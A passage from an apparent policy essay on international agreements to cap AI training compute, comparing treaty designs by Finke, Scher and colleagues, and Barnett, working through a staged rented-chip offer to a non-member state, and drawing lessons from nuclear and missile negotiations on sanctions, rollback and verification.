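Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to refuse both the conditions and the extension. Members would also face the last-step problem as the deadline approached, and Finke warns that developers might use the time to prepare for a burst of work.

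Scher and colleagues would instead keep their treaty in force indefinitely. They would consider lifting the restrictions only after years of success in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), along with strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project.

The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

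Governments could reward good conduct by raising the training limit in small steps, but they could not fully reverse the reward. A model trained while the limit was 10^25 FLOP would still exist after governments lowered the limit to 10^24 FLOP.

### What delay costs

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. Four are reversible: faulty hardware monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, refusal to accept international verification, and weak enforcement. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untraceable chips. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including progress in training methods and the development of a dangerous model.

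Three of the four reversible problems are political, so better offers or firmer threats might solve them later. Bargaining can do little about a discovery that researchers have already published. The order in which governments act matters because the technical problems can become permanent while the political ones are still under negotiation.

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Negotiators took 20 months to turn the interim nuclear deal with Iran into a final agreement. If talks on an AI limit took as long, a developer could build the same model at the end with about 1/6 of the original computation at the lower rate, and less than 1/900 at the higher one. At either rate, a threshold that seemed safe when talks began would be too high by the time they ended.

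Barnett recommends that, before any treaty, governments trace chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps cost relatively little and don't commit a government to a ban. They would also preserve a coalition's bargaining power, since it can't withhold chips that anyone can buy elsewhere.

### A staged offer with rented computing power

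Suppose that a state outside the coalition has 20,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. The coalition has imposed sanctions and wants it to join. An invented offer might look like this:

| Step | Coalition | Revocable? | Target | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rents it the use of 5,000 chips abroad | Yes, within a day | Declares its chips and stops large training runs | Training can resume, but the coalition keeps the information |
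| 2 | Suspends sanctions and rents it 10,000 more | Yes | Admits inspectors and replaces the fast links between its chips with slow ones | Yes, after some work |
| 3 | Gives it methods for testing dangerous models | No | Moves 10,000 chips to a monitored site in a neutral country | Only with the host's consent |
| 4 | Sells it 2,000 new chips for its monitored site | No, though the coalition can refuse replacements | Joins the treaty and accepts permanent monitoring | Yes, at the risk of sanctions or attack |
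| 5 | Keeps renting it chips while inspections succeed | Yes | Keeps to the limit | Yes |

The second step uses slow links because, with current methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. A data centre with slow connections can therefore still serve customers but can't easily train large models.

Renting computing power to the target state, the last row of the table, provides the continuing benefit that a staged deal needs. If the target would gain 5 by breaking the limit, but expects to rent computing power worth 2 a year for three more years, it would lose 6 by cheating, more than it would gain. If the coalition had instead delivered chips worth 6 at the start, the target could cheat and keep them. But if the target sees only an even chance that the coalition will keep renting to it while it complies, the expected value of the rental falls to 3, which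 is less than the gain from cheating.

The target might keep 10,000 of its own chips at home as insurance against a cutoff. These would look to the coalition like preparation for cheating, because they could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in 28 hours. Iran's breakout time under the 2015 nuclear agreement was about a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger, since existing models have already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe. The same chips would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

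Delivered chips would be partly revocable if they contained a lock that several governments had to keep renewing. The target state would then have to trust those governments as much as it would the owner of rented chips, so it might value the delivered chips no more than rented ones. No comparable mechanism could revoke a published training method or a released model. The coalition should therefore share only methods that it would be content for a cheating state to keep. Tests for dangerous abilities may qualify, though some safety research also makes models more capable.

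The target takes an irreversible risk in the first step. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in declared sites are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty. They would also be easier to bomb if the coalition changed its mind without any breach. Saddam Hussein had a similar reason to fear inspectors, and a few thousand rented chips would not reassure a government that felt as threatened as he did.

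### What carries over from earlier negotiations

Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions deters dependent states probably applies best to limits on AI training, because most states depend heavily on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. It is less relevant to China, which has its own chip industry, and to any state that already has enough chips.

Deterrence also matters more for AI because rollback is much harder to prove. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch workers demolish a reactor. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that developers make many copies during training. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it, so it would have trouble getting anything in return, even from a coalition willing to make the trade.

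The North Korean freeze did not cover uranium enrichment, which shows why a limit should be defined broadly. Scher and colleagues avoid the most obvious gap by limiting further training of old models as well as the training of new ones. The nearest equivalent to a secret enrichment plant may be distributed training, in which a developer splits one run across many small clusters that each fall below the limit. Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, but some would require much more intrusive monitoring.

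Leaving an offer open for years would work less well for limits on AI training than it did for missiles. Reagan's zero option stayed open for six years before Gorbachev accepted most of it. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 700-fold over six years. An AI offer that stayed open would therefore need a lower computation threshold every year, so the terms would get worse for a government that was still deciding. That might lead the government to decide sooner, or it might convince it that the coalition would never stop asking for more.

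Another difficulty is that private companies own most AI chips and employ most of the people who know how to use them, whereas the superpowers owned the missiles they destroyed. A government that signed a limit would have to compensate these companies or force them to comply, and Barnett expects them to lobby against it. Scher and colleagues suggest buying the chips outright or offering subsidised electricity to owners who move them. Companies can also undermine a promised reward. A government can license the rental of computing power but cannot make a cloud company accept the customer, just as Washington could not make European banks return to Iran.

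Verification is the least settled part of all these designs. Data centre inspectors would have a harder task than the missile inspectors at Votkinsk, because they would have to tell banned training from permitted use on the same chips. Scher and colleagues think current chips are not secure enough for remote verification. They propose stationing inspectors on site and switching the chips off where that is not enough. Inspectors could easily confirm that chips were off, but members would then lose the use of them, which is most of what the treaty offers.
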